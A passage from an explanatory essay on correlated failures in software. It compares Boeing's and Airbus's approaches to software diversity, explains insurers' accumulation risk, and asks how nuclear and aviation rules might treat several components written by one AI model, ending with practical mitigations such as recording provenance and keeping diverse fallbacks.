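Lack of time, as well as the engineering argument, may have led Boeing to give up the separate teams. The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995) reported that Boeing had to give up "a conservative development strategy", possibly meaning the separate teams, as it hurried to meet its delivery deadline. The final version of the key flight-control software arrived eleven months late.

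Airbus's second type of computer helps most when a programmer or tool introduces an error that the other team avoids, while Boeing's closer communication helps most when the requirement itself is wrong. The experiments on separately written programs partly support both policies, because the versions did share faults but voting still removed many failures. They cannot show which company's aircraft has safer software, because nobody has built the same aircraft both ways.

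AI generators weaken Boeing's objection that a second human team takes money and engineers away from work on the requirements. A second AI-written program costs little, so a company can commission one and still spend most of its effort on clarifying what the program should do. Boeing's other objection still applies, because two models can misinterpret the same faulty requirement or implement it as written.

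### How insurers treat losses that arrive together

Insurance depends on claims being mostly independent, which lets an insurer predict their total without knowing who will claim. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year. It should expect to pay about $100 million, and if the losses are independent, the chance of paying more than $150 million is below one in 100,000.

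Now suppose that all the clients rely on software with the same flaw, and there is a 1 percent chance each year that an attacker exploits it everywhere. The insurer's average cost is the same, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other, which could bankrupt it. It might go many years without a claim before that happened, so past claims would be a poor guide to setting premiums.

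Insurers call this build-up of exposure to one cause *accumulation*. To limit it, they can exclude a cause altogether, as many policies exclude war, or cap the total they will pay for one event. They can also pass part of the risk to reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, or take on fewer clients who depend on the same supplier. Some of these measures only change who bears the loss. If the insurer in the example caps its payments for one event at $500 million, its clients bear the other $9.5 billion.

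An insurer that covers users of AI-written software faces the same difficulty. Two clients in different industries and countries may look unrelated but use programs from the same generator. Assessing each client separately does not show how many would claim at once. To estimate that, the insurer would need to know which generators its clients use and for what.

### Whether the rules cover AI-written components

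Nuclear and aviation regulators appear to have no rule specifically for several components written by the same AI model. The closest provision is probably the NRC's condition that diverse portions of a system must not share engineering tools whose failure could affect them all. An AI model that writes the software for two such portions would seem to be such a tool. If so, two programs written by one model would not meet the condition just by using different algorithms or programming languages.

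Regulators have begun to examine the use of AI more broadly. A contractor, SwRI, reviewed the NRC's regulatory guides and identified 71 with potential gaps where AI may be used, according to slides by an NRC working group. SwRI recommended general guides on matters that affect many areas, including software development with AI. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the guides on safety software were judged adequate for AI too, though they may need additions.

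In aviation, developers may have to *qualify* a software tool, which means showing that they can trust its output without checking all of it again. Pothon, in *Dissimilar tools*, asks whether two separately developed tools could replace one qualified tool. Certification authorities may give different answers, because the applicable standards give no guidance. Qualifying a large language model does not seem feasible at present, so a developer might propose to compare the output of two models instead. The developer would then have to show that the two models do not make the same mistakes. Five models from four companies all invented some of the same package names, which suggests that this would be difficult.

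### Practices that other users can adopt

A company outside these industries can start by recording which generator made each program or design. The record should include the model version, the instructions it received, the libraries it used and the source of the tests, since programs that share any of these can fail together. If the door alarm fails when the clocks go back, the company can then look up every program with the same origin and check it for the same mistake. Without such a record, the company cannot tell whether two programs meet the NRC's condition on shared tools, and its insurer cannot estimate accumulation.

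The company can also use the record to limit how many critical programs depend on one generator or one library, just as an insurer limits how much it could lose from one cause. Dividing work among several generators can make moderate losses more frequent, as earlier examples showed, so the limit should reflect how many failures the company could handle at once. Releasing programs in stages, as CrowdStrike now does with its rules, also limits exposure.

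Finally, each critical program needs a fallback from a different source. A door alarm written by a second AI model may not be different enough, because it may also subtract one clock reading from another. A better choice is a thermostat that sounds a bell when the cold store becomes too warm. It measures temperature instead of how long the door has been open, and the NRC's policy allows a backup to do a different job in this way. The thermostat needs no clock, so it works as usual on the night the clocks change. However, it will react later than a working door alarm, and the company must test it regularly.
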